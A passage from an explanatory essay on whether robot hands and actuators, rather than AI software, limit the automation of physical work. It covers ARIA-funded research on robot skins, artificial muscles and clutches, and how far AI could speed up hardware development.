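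| Reach the cabinet and open it | Cross floors, climb some stairs and open many doors | Clear routes and standard latches | Ladders and crawl spaces |
| Remove the unit | Turn screws that are in view and within reach | Units can slide out on rails | Hidden or seized screws |
| Disconnect and reconnect cables | Handle some plugs in plain view | Plugs can join automatically as the unit slides in | Stiff cables and plugs behind other parts |
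| Fit the new unit | Position a rigid object accurately | Metal pins can guide it into place | Awkward openings |
| Test the repair | Measure voltages and signals | Units can test themselves | Little |

An AGI could find an electrical fault and plan the repair, which is much of what a skilled electrician contributes. But its robot still has to complete every physical step. Even with a perfect diagnosis, if the robot can't push in the last plug, the electrical cabinet won't work and a person has to come.

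### Floppy cables, hidden plugs and stuck bolts

A rigid part is fairly easy to track because six numbers describe where it is and which way it faces, three for each. A cable can also bend, so a robot that treats it as 20 short segments, linked by 19 joints that each bend in two directions, needs another 38 numbers. The robot grips the cable in only one or two places, so it doesn't directly control how most of the joints bend.

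This is why people still assemble most wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cable in cars and other machines. Equipment can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but Binder knows of no machine that routes a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only starting to route single wires into clamps. Harnesses also come in so many versions that it has been cheaper to hire people than to build a machine for each.

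Better AI should help a lot with cables, because much of the difficulty is predicting how they will move, and video models are getting better at that. A robot may also need to sense when the cable starts to pull or slip. Binder thinks grippers and sensors could approximate this reflex, so he considers cables an easier problem than work out of sight.

A robot connecting a plug behind a panel can't see the socket, so it has to rely on touch. Suppose it can locate the socket only to within a 10 mm square, but has to line up the plug to within 1 mm. It could try all of the roughly 100 positions in under two minutes, at one second per try. A person would probably feel the rim of the socket and find the opening after a few tries. AI could therefore make up for some missing touch by systematically trying positions, but each blind push might bend a pin, and without force sensing the robot might not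 detect the damage.

Robots might not need human-like skin for tasks that people do by feel. In a conversation with Cotra and Lee about whether robot hands have good enough touch, Clara Collier relays an argument that other sensors could make up for limited touch, as lidar supplements the cameras in driverless cars. A thin camera beside the gripper could let a robot see some of the plugs that a person has to find by feel, but the robot's own fingers would block its view of others.

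Large forces are awkward in tight spaces for a more mechanical reason. Suppose it takes 100 newton-metres to loosen a bolt:

force on the spanner = torque ÷ spanner length

To loosen the bolt with a 0.5 m spanner, a robot has to push with 200 newtons. If the cabinet only has room for a 0.15 m spanner, the robot has to push with 667 newtons. A 35 kg humanoid standing on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 starts to slide at about 206 newtons, so it could just loosen the bolt with the long spanner but not with the short one, however strong its arms were.

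Clamping the robot in place, as Binder suggests, would often solve this, provided there is something solid to hold or room for a heavy weight on wheels. An impact wrench, which turns a bolt with rapid blows, would also reduce the force the robot has to resist. None of this requires a new kind of actuator. The worst jobs combine all these difficulties, such as removing a seized bolt hidden behind a bundle of cables.

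### How reliable is "a few percent"?

Binder guesses that a few percent of the industrial economy's tasks would be beyond today's machines, even with better AI. Companies could automate a larger share, but only awkwardly, because those tasks use equipment designed for human hands.

His guess fits his other figures. Maintenance and repair makes up 6% of the labour, and he thinks the hardest tasks are a minority of that, so they come to less than 3%. Adding some factory work, such as wire harnesses, brings the total to a few percent.

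But this is still a judgement. Binder says that a rigorous assessment of construction would grade each task by whether machines have already done it, plausibly could do it, or whether it would be truly hard for them, and that he hasn't done this. If a quarter of field work turned out to be beyond present machines, the unautomated share would rise by about 2.6 percentage points. That would nearly double a share of 3%, and so nearly halve how far output could grow before workers ran short.

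O*NET's descriptions also leave out details that decide whether a robot can do the job. As *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out, a task that looks suitable for AI from its description may depend on physical access or exact execution. "Replace a faulty part" could mean sliding a unit out of an open rack or reaching behind a boiler. Gao and Huang (2026) used AI and human experts to break 1,961 of O*NET's activities into 15,817 small actions, an average of eight each. If a robot can't do one of those actions, the job could still need a person.

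Binder's weighting may also understate how much of the work is manual, because it counts the people who perform an activity rather than the hours they spend on it. If two of a bricklayer's five listed activities are manual, a simple count of tasks makes the job 40% manual, even if the bricklayer spends nearly all day laying bricks. In one small group of maintenance and construction jobs, physical tasks take 81% of working hours, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025). If hands-on work filled 60% of the hours in Binder's economy instead of 33%, and the same fraction of it were too hard for robots, a residual of 3% would become about 5.5%.

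His estimate could also be too high because he selects the occupations assuming that production methods stay the same. In an economy run by machines, there would be a strong incentive to eliminate the tasks that machines do badly.

### Cooking, cleaning, care and surgery

Wiseman's standard is all physical labour, which includes much that Binder leaves out. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that physical work takes up about 35% of working hours across the US economy. For about 40% of workers, including cooks, drivers and care aides, it takes up more than half the working day.

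| Type of work | Technology could do | People would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 13% of US hours | 22% |
| Other | 44% | 21% |

By this estimate, robots could do a little over a third of today's physical work. The estimate is generous in that it counts abilities shown only in a laboratory and ignores cost, but it is limited by today's software as well as today's robot hardware. The 22% left to people therefore includes some work that robots could do with better AI alone, and nobody has measured how much.

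In surgery, a lack of skilled control can be mistaken for a hardware limit. McKinsey Global Institute says robots would still need to master handling surgical instruments and grasping delicate objects. Yet surgeons already operate through robots, so for those operations at least, the hardware exists but lacks a surgeon's control. Emergency surgery on an unpredictable injury could be different, because the robot might need instruments and a sense of touch that existing systems don't have.

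Kitchens and bathrooms vary from one building to the next, but most cooking and cleaning needs little force and is done where a robot can see it. Robots with simple grippers have already made sandwiches and washed greasy pans. Software is therefore more likely than hardware to be the obstacle for much housework, though a robot that regularly cleaned bathrooms would also have to withstand water and chemicals.

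Care work requires both strength and gentleness. Suppose a robot helps a 70 kg man out of bed by taking half his weight on two arms, at a distance of 40 cm. Each shoulder must supply about 69 newton-metres of torque to support his weight, plus about 17 to hold up an arm as heavy as the KAIST arm. The KAIST actuators could hold that load for almost two minutes, longer than the lift should take. So motors are strong enough, but the robot would also have to give way when he stumbled and keep hold of him if its power failed. Care work may also allow far fewer mistakes than warehouse work.

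Better hardware won't necessarily replace people even when it can do the task. Of the 22% of hours in which people would still do physical work, 8 percentage points also require social or emotional skills. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* argues that pupils benefit from having a teacher in the room, and notes that districts with remote learning had significantly worse results during the pandemic. That is evidence that physical presence matters, but it doesn't show whether a robot in the room would help as much as a human. If people prefer a human nurse or teacher, better robot hands won't change that preference.

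Other rankings of jobs by exposure to automation don't settle how much physical work better AI would leave undone. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, finds construction, farming and maintenance among the least exposed, while Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, rank construction and farming among the most exposed. The two rankings measure different things. Schaal scores tasks on how difficult they are for AI to learn, using features such as how much data exists and how much of the skill is hard to put into words.

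Sartor and colleagues asked a language model how closely 16 robot capabilities relate to the abilities each job uses, and deliberately ignored whether current hardware is good enough. Hand sewers rank near the top because their job depends on dexterity, which roboticists are trying to build, but the ranking doesn't show that a robot can sew by hand today. Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound on where automation could affect work.

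Legate-Yang and Massenkoff (2026) score each physical O*NET task by whether a robot has demonstrated it. This is closer to the grading that Binder skipped but, like McKinsey's estimate, it doesn't show why robots haven't done a task. If no robot has ever tied steel reinforcing bars in a trench, the reason could be inadequate hands, inadequate software or a lack of customers.

### Should the robot change, or the job?

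Many manual tasks exist only because people do the work. Binder compares a robot holding a power tool to a programming agent typing on a keyboard. The agent sends its text directly to the computer, and a robot can have the tool mounted on its arm, so it doesn't need fingers to hold the tool or a trigger to start it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, takes this further. Drexler, in *Toward deep automation*, considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A thousand general-purpose robots could each make the whole product. Alternatively, a factory could pass it along a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. At equal speed, both arrangements finish products at the same rate. But Drexler supposes that each simple device works 10 times as fast and costs a hundredth as much, which gives

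output per unit of cost = 10 × 100 = 1,000 times as much

The numbers are illustrative, but most factory automation already works this way. Bottling plants, for example, fill bottles with nozzles rather than robot hands. Designing such devices is expensive, but Drexler expects AI to make it cheaper. He thinks AI's ability to design this machinery matters more than its ability to control robots.

His arithmetic depends on repeating the same motions many times, so it doesn't apply to one-off repairs or to assembling a new production line. Drexler considers such assembly one of the hardest things to automate but also one of the least important, because it happens rarely. In an economy that doubled every year, though, it would happen constantly. He replies in a note that at such a scale it would make sense to mass-produce the production machinery too, with people helping where necessary.

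Redesign can also reduce the work left on site. Manufacturers already build and test whole electrical rooms in factories and deliver them as units. Airlines and data centres replace a failed module and repair it on a bench, where a robot would have good light and room to move. But a company has to keep spare modules in stock and may throw away an expensive one because of a minor fault. Many companies would probably accept these costs if labour were the scarce input.

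A good enough humanoid, by contrast, could use the existing stairs, tools and access panels, so nobody would have to rebuild anything. It could also move from one odd job to the next. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become essential for the many tasks that no one would design a special machine for. She compares this with AI software, where specialised programs mastered arithmetic and chess before general models took on a broad mix of harder tasks.

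Lee thinks a cheaper and more durable machine will usually win, even if it does only 90% of a job and a person has to set a box of parts beside it. People and robots would then go on working together. But a simple arm on wheels could carry the box, and Amazon already uses more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses. People might keep such jobs for a while because they are cheap to employ, but robot bodies already have the abilities these jobs require. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with "bigger knobs".

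How much that redesign could achieve depends on the age of the equipment. If the stock of machinery doubled every year, equipment from before the boom would be half of it after one year and about 3% after five, even if nobody scrapped anything. Most repairs would soon be on machines designed for robots to repair. Growth would start more slowly than that, so old power stations and mines would matter most in the first few years, when people would still be available to work on them. Companies could also scrap some of the most awkward equipment.

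Houses are different, because they last for decades and their owners have little reason to rebuild them for robots. A robot plumber would still have to reach behind a bath. To do all physical labour, and not just the work that growth needs, robots will have to work in places like these as they are, and that is where they would most need better hands and touch sensors.

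## What new hardware is being developed, and how fast has hardware improved?

A robot plumber working by touch behind a bath would need better fingers than today's robots have. Wiseman's examples of the inventions required come from Robot Dexterity, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research. The programme funds new robot skins, muscles and replacements for gearboxes, each of which could be a leap in hardware.

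### What ARIA is paying for

Jenny Read, a vision scientist who directs the programme, thinks better AI will do little for dexterity without comparable advances in hardware. In *Robotic Dexterity* (2024), she criticises what she calls the Genesis paradigm, in which engineers build a body and programmers then bring it to life, as God does with Adam. She wants engineers to develop body and control together, as evolution does, so that the body's mechanics handle some of the control. *Physical AI* (2026) gives two examples. A springy fixture can guide a peg into a hole when the robot's aim is slightly off, and a hand with fewer motors than joints can wrap itself around whatever it grasps.

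Read also rejects teleoperation as a test of a robot's hardware. She argues that the human brain is adaptable enough to make up for bad hardware, and that imitating it could take a lot of expensive computing when a better hand would be simpler. This is sensible advice for building a robot today, but it does not help Wiseman's argument, which assumes a superintelligent controller. If a clever enough controller can make up for a poor body, the body matters less, unless the computing costs more than the labour it replaces.

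ARIA's *Robot Dexterity Call for proposals* (2024) limits the programme to manufacturing, laboratory work and waste, rather than all physical labour. Read aims for transformative change within five years. She expects better manipulation to bring many more robots into warehouses and recycling, but few into homes. She calls personal care "exceptionally challenging" even for robots that only assist.

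ARIA's robot dexterity programme started with £57 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*. By December 2026 its budget had grown to £94 million, according to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*. In its 2024 call, ARIA set aside £26 million for about 15 projects on new components, or roughly £1.7 million each. It set no common target for the strength of artificial muscles or the sensitivity of artificial skin, and asked applicants to propose their own.

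In the same call, ARIA worried that the programme might produce only "interesting lab demos". Much of the later money is meant to prevent that. ARIA is offering up to £20 million to turn its teams' components into products, and up to £10 million for a partner to run a workshop where the teams can do this. It also wants common standards for touch data, which might help because skills learned with one touch sensor rarely carry over to another.

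### A skin that detects slipping

Touchlab, one of the companies in the programme, makes TACTO, an electronic skin for robot fingertips. ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) interviews Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, and Rich Walker of Shadow Robot, which makes the Shadow hand. Touchlab prints the skin from a composite material, and the skin measures how force spreads across the fingertip when it touches something. Software looks for the first tiny movement of an object starting to slide, so the robot can tighten its grip or move a finger before the object falls.

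Touchlab tested the skin by having a robot hand hold melting ice, which keeps changing shape and gets harder to grip. Hussein thinks the test suggests that a robot may not need the most elaborate sensors, or very fast ones, to detect slipping.

An experimental gripper from outside the programme also suggests this. The fingers in *FORTE* (2025) have a clever design but use no new sensing material. They contain air channels that deform with the finger, and ordinary pressure sensors measure the change. The fingers can estimate forces of up to 8 newtons to within about 0.19 newtons. The sensors take 2,000 readings a second, enough to follow vibrations of up to 1,000 cycles a second. With these fingers, a robot picked up fragile, slippery and soft objects in about 285 of 310 attempts.

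Durability is a bigger problem. Hussein says touch sensors can do well in a controlled experiment but fall short on wear, repeatability or ease of fitting. TACTO kept working while many people tried it at a conference in June 2026, but that is much less use than the 7,200 grasps a busy factory robot makes each day. TACTO also covers only the fingertips, whereas people use their palms and the sides of their fingers too.

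Covering a whole hand usually means running many wires through a surface that bends. A University of Cambridge project in the programme avoids this with electrical impedance tomography. The skin is a single conducting sheet with electrodes that can sit around its edge. The system passes a small current between two neighbouring electrodes, measures the voltages at the others, then repeats this for the next pair. Pressing the sheet changes the voltages, and software works out where the pressure was. In the usual arrangement:

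independent measurements = electrodes × (electrodes − 3) ÷ 2

Sixteen electrodes give 104 measurements, and 47 give just over 1,000. Because the electrodes are at the edge of the skin, a tear or a bend in the middle would break no wires. But software has to reconstruct the pattern of pressure from those edge measurements, and the result is usually least detailed in the middle.

Walker judges progress by whether a robot can reliably unscrew lids from bottles of different sizes and materials. To do that, robots need durable skins and software that can use them, but they might not need a more sensitive material.

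### Muscles that work by static electricity

Engineers want new actuators for fingers because small motors are weak for their weight. Matching a man's pinch takes 5.6 newton-metres of torque at the base of a finger. The actuators in *Magnecko* (2025), a climbing robot, each weigh 510 g and reach 40 newton-metres. An actuator's mass tends to grow with its peak torque to the power of 0.666, so one that reached 5.6 newton-metres would weigh about 140 g. A human hand weighs about 400 g, so if a robot hand of the same weight had an actuator for each of 20 joints, the actuators could average at most 20 g. At that weight, the actuator at the base of the finger would be about a seventh of the usual weight for its torque.

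Static electricity might help. *Power from Potential* (Rauf, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews devices in which a high voltage makes two surfaces attract each other. The force grows with the area of the surfaces, but the weight grows with the volume, so a device a quarter of the size in every dimension pulls four times as hard for its weight. Its lever is also a quarter as long, so its torque per kilogram stays the same, whereas an ordinary actuator's would fall to about an eighth by the rule above. These devices also use very little current, so they should hold a load without heating up as a motor does.

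Artimus Robotics, an American company in the ARIA programme, makes an artificial muscle of this type, called a HASEL. It is a flat plastic pouch of oil with electrodes covering part of each side. When the power comes on, the electrodes zip together from the edge and squeeze the oil into the uncovered part. That part bulges, which shortens the pouch and pulls on whatever is attached to it. When the power goes off, the pouch relaxes.

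*A Sensorless, Inherently Compliant Anthropomorphic Musculoskeletal Hand Driven by Electrohydraulic Actuators* (Sonoda, Hinchet and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole hand built with HASEL muscles in its forearm. The muscles usually shorten by less than 15%, so the team ran each tendon round a pulley that doubled its travel and halved its force. Even so, the fingers bent only about 30 degrees instead of the intended 90. The team suspects that the muscles rubbed against each other when they bulged in the crowded forearm.

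The hand was also very weak. Its index finger pressed with 0.53 newtons and its thumb with 0.26, compared with about 70 newtons for a man's pinch. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, its pinch could hold only about 27 g. Sonoda and colleagues designed it for gentleness, not strength, and it picked up a paper balloon without damaging it. It could also detect contact from the current in its muscles, without touch sensors.

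In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, Nick Kellaris of Artimus says his team has increased its muscles' force-to-weight ratio tenfold since the project began and has built a first hand with them. He gives no starting figure. The result also depends on how far the muscle had contracted when the team measured it. In Sonoda and colleagues' hand, a 22 g pair of muscles pulled with 25.3 newtons at first but only 2.0 after shortening by 6 mm, a 13-fold drop within a single contraction. If a tenfold gain carried over to that hand, its index finger would press with about 5 newtons, less than the low-cost, motor-driven RAPID Hand.

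Bulk is a problem too. Rauf and colleagues give a typical pull of about 100,000 newtons per square metre for a related muscle, which uses a rubber film instead of oil. Suppose its tendon pulls on a finger 10 mm from the joint's axis:

tendon force = 5.6 newton-metres ÷ 0.01 m = 560 newtons

muscle cross-section = 560 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0056 m², or 56 cm²

That is about as thick as a man's forearm, and it would move only one finger at full strength. Such muscles would have to pull several times harder for their thickness before a forearm could hold enough of them to move a complete hand.

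Their pull depends on the voltage and the thickness of the insulation:

pressure between the electrodes ∝ (voltage ÷ insulation thickness)²

Sonoda and colleagues used 5,500 volts. Halving the film thickness would halve the voltage needed for the same pressure, but thinner films are harder to make, and a muscle of the same size would need more of them. If one film in a stack of rubber muscles breaks down electrically, the damage can spread to the rest. After a breakdown in a HASEL, the oil can flow back and restore the insulation. According to Rauf and colleagues, high-voltage power supplies are often bulky and expensive, and damp or dirt can make these devices work less well. *Physical AI* adds that materials drift and fatigue with use.

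Other teams in the programme are trying to remove these obstacles. According to techUK's *Robot Actuators* (2025), the Danish company Pliantics is changing the shape of rubber muscles to lower the voltage they need, and Elysium Robotics makes them as fibres that can be bundled together. A third company, Sangtera, wants to put a tiny fluid-driven actuator inside a finger joint and claims torque densities hundreds of times those of existing actuators. If a complete finger achieved even a tenth of that gain, it would exceed the sevenfold improvement calculated above.

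Muscles that run on pressurised fluid have different problems. *Physical AI* lists leakage, friction and the bulk of pumps and valves. Chandler's *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* describes how researchers at MIT and the Politecnico di Bari put a pump not much thicker than a toothpick between two muscle fibres. The pump adds electric charge to the fluid and drags it from one fibre to the other, so one contracts while the other relaxes. The system needs no outside tank or compressor. But if the pressure at the pump's inlet falls too low, bubbles form and can cause an electrical breakdown. The researchers prevent this by pressurising the fluid in advance, though too much pressure reduces how far the muscle can contract.

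ARIA's programme also included an air-driven muscle, which ARIA now lists as closed.

### Replacing gearboxes with magnets and clutches

Gearboxes add friction and weight to a joint and make it slow to give way when pushed. Wavedrives, a company in the programme, replaces the gear teeth with magnets that transmit force across a gap. Since the magnets don't touch, they should wear less and make less noise. According to techUK, the company claims high power and efficiency at low voltage but still has to shrink the device to fit a robot hand. Magnets slip if the load exceeds their pull, which protects the mechanism in a collision but limits how hard a small device can push.

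Clutches can reduce the number of motors a robot hand needs. Shadow Robot leads UPWARD, an ARIA project that aims to move all the joints of a hand without filling it with actuators (Shadow Robot, 2025). According to Inference, the clutches would send power from a single gearbox to different joints. ARIA is giving Shadow Robot and its partners £11 million for UPWARD and a second project on hand design.

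Such a hand already exists outside the programme. *Electrostatic Clutch-Based Mechanical Multiplexer with Increased Force Capability* (Amish, Auletta and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot hand in which one motor drives four movements. The motor turns two shafts in opposite directions. For each movement, a thin steel band wraps three-quarters of the way round each shaft, with an insulating film in between. Applying 1,000 volts to a band makes it cling to its shaft and turn with it, which drives a screw that pulls a tendon. Switching to the band on the other shaft reverses the screw. When both bands are off, friction in the screw holds the finger in place without power.

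A hand can then send its motor's full strength to one finger at a time. Each of the four outputs supplied about 11.7 newtons when all pulled together, while one pulling alone averaged 46 newtons, almost four times as much. The hand raised its vertical grip on a drill from 55 to 119 newtons by tightening its fingers in turn before pulling the trigger.

But the device measures 17 × 31 × 28 cm, or about 15 litres, and weighs 1.6 kg. Each further movement adds 110 g, so a hand with 20 movements would need about 3.3 kg of machinery. Between 84% and 90% of the energy is lost before it reaches the tendon, and the insulation fails at 1,200 volts, not far above the working voltage. The screws save power, but a push on the finger can't move them, so the finger lacks the ability to yield that engineers hoped to gain by removing gearboxes.

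### Sixty years of the two-finger gripper

The history of robot hands gives little reason to expect such problems to disappear quickly. The parallel gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand, and according to Brooks, no hand with jointed fingers is yet tough enough to replace it in industry.

Basic durability has taken a long time to achieve, even in robot hands built for research. The Engineer reports that Shadow Robot, which had been making hands for decades, spent about five years on a tougher one for Google DeepMind. DeepMind had found that no robot hardware used for machine learning was "really up to the job". Some robots fell apart when a learning program pushed them too hard, and others couldn't run for long without a restart.

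The gripper's long use is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because factories might have kept buying grippers even if a durable jointed hand had been on sale. Grippers are cheap, tough and good enough for many jobs, and until recently no software could make use of more fingers. Physical Intelligence's robots needed only two-fingered grippers to use a key and turn a sock inside out. Whether factories would switch to jointed hands is now easier to test, since Chinese shipments of dexterous hands were on course to more than triple in 2026.

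### Why low gears helped robots learn to walk

Robot legs improved much faster. Sangbae Kim's group at MIT developed shock-absorbing actuators that combine strong, flat motors with low-ratio gearboxes. These actuators let robots survive learning to walk by trial and error, and Kim calls the hardware "the enabler".

A low gear ratio makes a robot's foot hit the ground more softly, but it also multiplies the motor's torque less, so the motor itself must be strong. The motor in *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton with High Backdrivability* (2020) weighs 274 g and can sustain 2.2 newton-metres of torque, which 10:1 gears can raise to at most 22 newton-metres.

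The exoskeleton's motor has its rotor on the outside and sustains about 11 times as much torque per kilogram as the catalogue motor its designers compared it with. *Magnecko* uses an intermediate gear ratio of 18:1, because a climbing robot has to support its weight for long periods.

Kim's case is good evidence for Wiseman's view that software can be stuck until someone improves the body. It gives little evidence that the improvement has to be a new kind of component, because the actuator's designers used a motor and gears and changed the motor's shape and the gear ratio. The actuator also doesn't solve every problem with walking. In ARIA's review of its first year, Read and her colleague Radhika Gudipati describe walking robots as far less efficient than they need to be, with a lot of energy wasted as heat.

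### Cheaper robots and better robots

How fast hardware has improved depends heavily on whether one measures price or ability. The table compares older and newer robot hands, and includes computing for comparison. Each row about hands compares just two products, often from different makers, so the rates are rough.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Average change a year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
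| Transistors in a desktop computer | 1970s | 100 million times as many | +45% | 2 years |
| Weight a robot hand can hold | 9 kg (2010) | 30 kg | +8% | 9 years |
| Force at a robot's fingertip | 22 newtons (2010) | 34 newtons | +3% | 25 years |
| Price of a hand with 20 or more driven joints | $100,000 (2000s) | $6,500 | −13% | 5 years |

The last row assumes that the Shadow hand already cost $100,000 twenty years ago. The price of robot hands has improved faster than their strength, and nothing about them has improved as quickly as computing.

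The results for large actuators are similar. *Magnecko*'s actuators reach 78 newton-metres per kilogram, and those in the KAIST arm, published a year later, reach 120. But the KAIST actuators produce 4.5 times the torque, and bigger actuators are normally stronger for their weight. From their size alone, we would expect about 130 newton-metres per kilogram, so the higher figure isn't evidence of progress.

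Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, which closely matches the price falls that Goldman Sachs has reported or forecast. Prices halve in 1.4 years if they fall 40% a year, and in 4.3 years if they fall 15% a year. But cheaper robots can't necessarily do new jobs, and average prices can also fall because makers sell weaker robots. Unitree's G1, for example, costs only $13,500 but can't replace a strong industrial arm.

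The robot's purchase price is also often a small part of the total cost. If setting up a factory arm costs three times as much as the arm, halving the arm's price cuts the total by only an eighth.

Forethought bases its forecast of faster growth on experience curves, which describe how costs fall as an industry makes more of something. The usual rule is that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage:

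cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − fall per doubling)ⁿ

Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If cheaper robots are the only reason for the faster growth, their cost has to halve over the same period. That requires a cost cut of 50% per doubling if there is one doubling, 21% if there are three, or 13% if there are five. At 21% per doubling, a 40% fall in a single year would require total production to grow about fivefold. A young industry can grow that fast for a while, and makers of humanoids and dexterous hands have been expanding from a very small base. Such growth is much harder for industrial arms, since the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

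A robot's abilities can also improve quickly when the product is new. When Unitree improved the G1, which had been overheating, the share of time it could work at least doubled, from about 8–14% to 33–60%. Motors and gears are old technology and improve slowly, but engineers are still finding large gains by combining them in better ways.

### Leaps or refinement?

Nearly all the gains in robots' abilities so far have come from familiar parts. Low gears made legs tougher, metal plates kept a racing humanoid cool, soft belts let a gripper turn a pen, and cheap microphones let XPRIZE operators feel a rough stone. Many of the candidates for a leap in hardware also rely on long-known effects. Rauf and colleagues trace rubber muscles to an 1880 experiment, and Amish and colleagues trace electrostatic clutches to 1923 or earlier, but neither is yet a standard part of robot hands.

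But they won't necessarily take another century. Electrostatic clutches have only recently become strong enough to be useful, and Artimus already sells its artificial muscles for underwater robots and industrial equipment. Spending on this hardware is still small. ARIA plans to spend £26 million on components, a tiny fraction of the $17.5 billion in operators' wages that closing the data gap might take.

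Binder can fairly say that refinement has achieved more than its critics expected. But the successes are a biased sample, because companies choose problems they can solve with parts they can buy. Recent progress is a useful guide to how long the remaining work by feel will take if that work needs only tougher skins and better-packed motors. But it may need an artificial muscle several times stronger than any today. In that case, falling robot prices are almost no help in predicting the date, because an experience curve starts only once there is a working product.

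## How much could advanced AI speed up hardware research?

Engineers usually develop a new skin for a robot's fingertip by repeating a cycle. They come up with an idea, simulate it, mix the material, build a prototype and measure how well it senses force. Then they use the skin heavily for weeks to see how it wears, and change the design. Better AI can speed up the thinking in each cycle, but the rubber still takes time to cure and to wear out.

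The durations below are invented, to show how one round might divide up.

| Step | What happens | Kind of work | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Choose how the skin will sense contact | Thinking | 10 |
| Simulation | Predict its readings and compare layouts | Thinking | 20 |
| Material | Mix, cure and check samples | Physical | 6 |
| Prototype | Print the circuit and attach the skin | Physical | 6 |
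| Bench test | Press the skin with known forces | Physical | 3 |
| Wear test | Use the skin hard for a month | Physical | 30 |
| Redesign | Explain the faults and change the design | Thinking | 15 |

The round takes 90 days, and thinking takes up 45 of them. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast:

speed-up of the whole round = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here p is 0.5, so thinking ten times as fast makes the round 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace, because the 45 days of physical work would remain.

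Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *House of Dextra*, timed a real round of designing and building a whole robot hand. Their software searched 2,000 designs in simulation, and they built the best ones from 3D-printed parts and ordinary motors. For one hand, the computing took about 6.5 hours, printing 12, assembly 0.8, and getting the control policy to work on the real hand 2. Computing was 30% of the total, so infinitely fast computers would have made the round only 1.4 times as fast. These times leave out the work of developing the method, which a capable AI could also shorten. They also leave out wear testing, a month of which would have reduced computing's share of the round to less than 1%.

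### Fewer rounds, more prototypes and faster wear tests

The formula assumes that a project needs as many rounds as before and that the physical steps take just as long, but AI could change both.

Choosing experiments better would mean fewer rounds. In a self-driving laboratory, machines carry out experiments and an algorithm uses the results to pick the next one. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed published comparisons and found that such algorithms typically reached a given result with a sixth as many experiments. Suppose one recipe in 100 makes a good enough skin. Someone choosing at random would need 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one, while an algorithm that needed a sixth as many would take 11 or 12.

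However, most of the comparisons were with random choice, and most reused old data instead of running new experiments. Engineers don't choose at random, so the saving over a skilled person is probably smaller. On the other hand, a superintelligent AI might choose much better than these algorithms do.

Laboratories can also test many prototypes at once. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robotic Testing Platform for Pipelined Discovery of Resilient Soft Actuators*, built a robot that measures how long rubber-film artificial muscles last, two at a time. The team tried 16 combinations of voltage and speed, for up to three hours per muscle. Testing three muscles at each combination would take up to 144 hours one at a time, or three days on this robot. A robot with room for 20 muscles could finish in about seven hours. But researchers can't use the result of one test to plan another that runs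 at the same time, so ten times as many tests don't make research ten times as fast.

Wear tests can run faster than normal use, too. Li and colleagues ran muscles for ten hours at one contraction a second, or 36,000 contractions. A hand that grasps something every 10 seconds would take 100 hours to do as many. Raising the voltage also wears them out sooner. At 35 volts per micrometre of film, every muscle lasted at least three hours, but at 50 volts they lasted less than 25 minutes on average.

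A harsh test can lead engineers to choose the wrong design. The best recipe the team found at one contraction a second used the standard amount of carbon nanotubes in the electrodes, but the best one at 50 contractions a second and a slightly higher voltage used more. Li and colleagues also warn that a muscle can complete a huge number of fast contractions without ageing as it would in longer use. Engineers therefore still need some full-length tests to check the accelerated ones.

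The next table illustrates how all these gains could combine for the fingertip skin, but it is not a forecast. It assumes that the project takes eight rounds today, that AI thinks 50 times as fast as people, and that better choices and parallel tests cut the rounds to three. It also assumes that accelerated wear tests take three days instead of 30, but that the project ends with one full-length test.

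| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 90 | 720 | – |
| Faster thinking | 8 | 46 | 367 | 2.0 |
| Fewer rounds as well | 3 | 46 | 138 | 5.2 |
| Accelerated wear tests as well | 3 | 19 | 87, including the final test | 8.3 |

Most of the 87 days are spent making skins, testing them on the bench and running the final wear test. If the skin failed the wear test, another round and another full-length wear test would add 49 days. If a skin had to last a year and nobody could safely accelerate its ageing, the final test alone would take a year.

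### How far can simulation replace tests?

With good enough simulations, many rounds wouldn't need a prototype. Wiseman considers this the central issue, and expects very good AI to "minimise, but not totally eliminate" the physical rounds. He points out in his Inference essay that models of new materials need experimental data, so making and testing prototypes would come to determine the speed of research.

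Simulation can already predict some hardware properties well. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes software that optimised an actuator's motor and gears together. The finished actuator weighed 729 g, 5.8% more than predicted. A simple statistical rule in *Draft*, which estimates an actuator's mass from its torque, is much less accurate and is typically off by a factor of 1.28.

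Contact between objects is harder to simulate. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines a simulated test in which a robot puts a can in a basket. In one attempt, the can and basket overlapped by 27.5 mm and the can reached 21.8 m/s. Of 24 contacts traced to the start of such errors, the simulator had registered 20 between parts that weren't touching. After a repair to the simulator, the overlap stayed within 5 mm and the can's speed stayed below 1 m/s. A capable AI could presumably make such repairs, but an overlap of even a few millimetres would make a simulation useless for designing a thin robot skin.

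In simulation, Fay and colleagues' best hand turned objects at a rate of one rotation every 3.4 seconds. With eight real objects for which they list times, it took 9.5 seconds on average, nearly three times as long. Some of the difference may be because the real objects weren't the same as the simulated ones.

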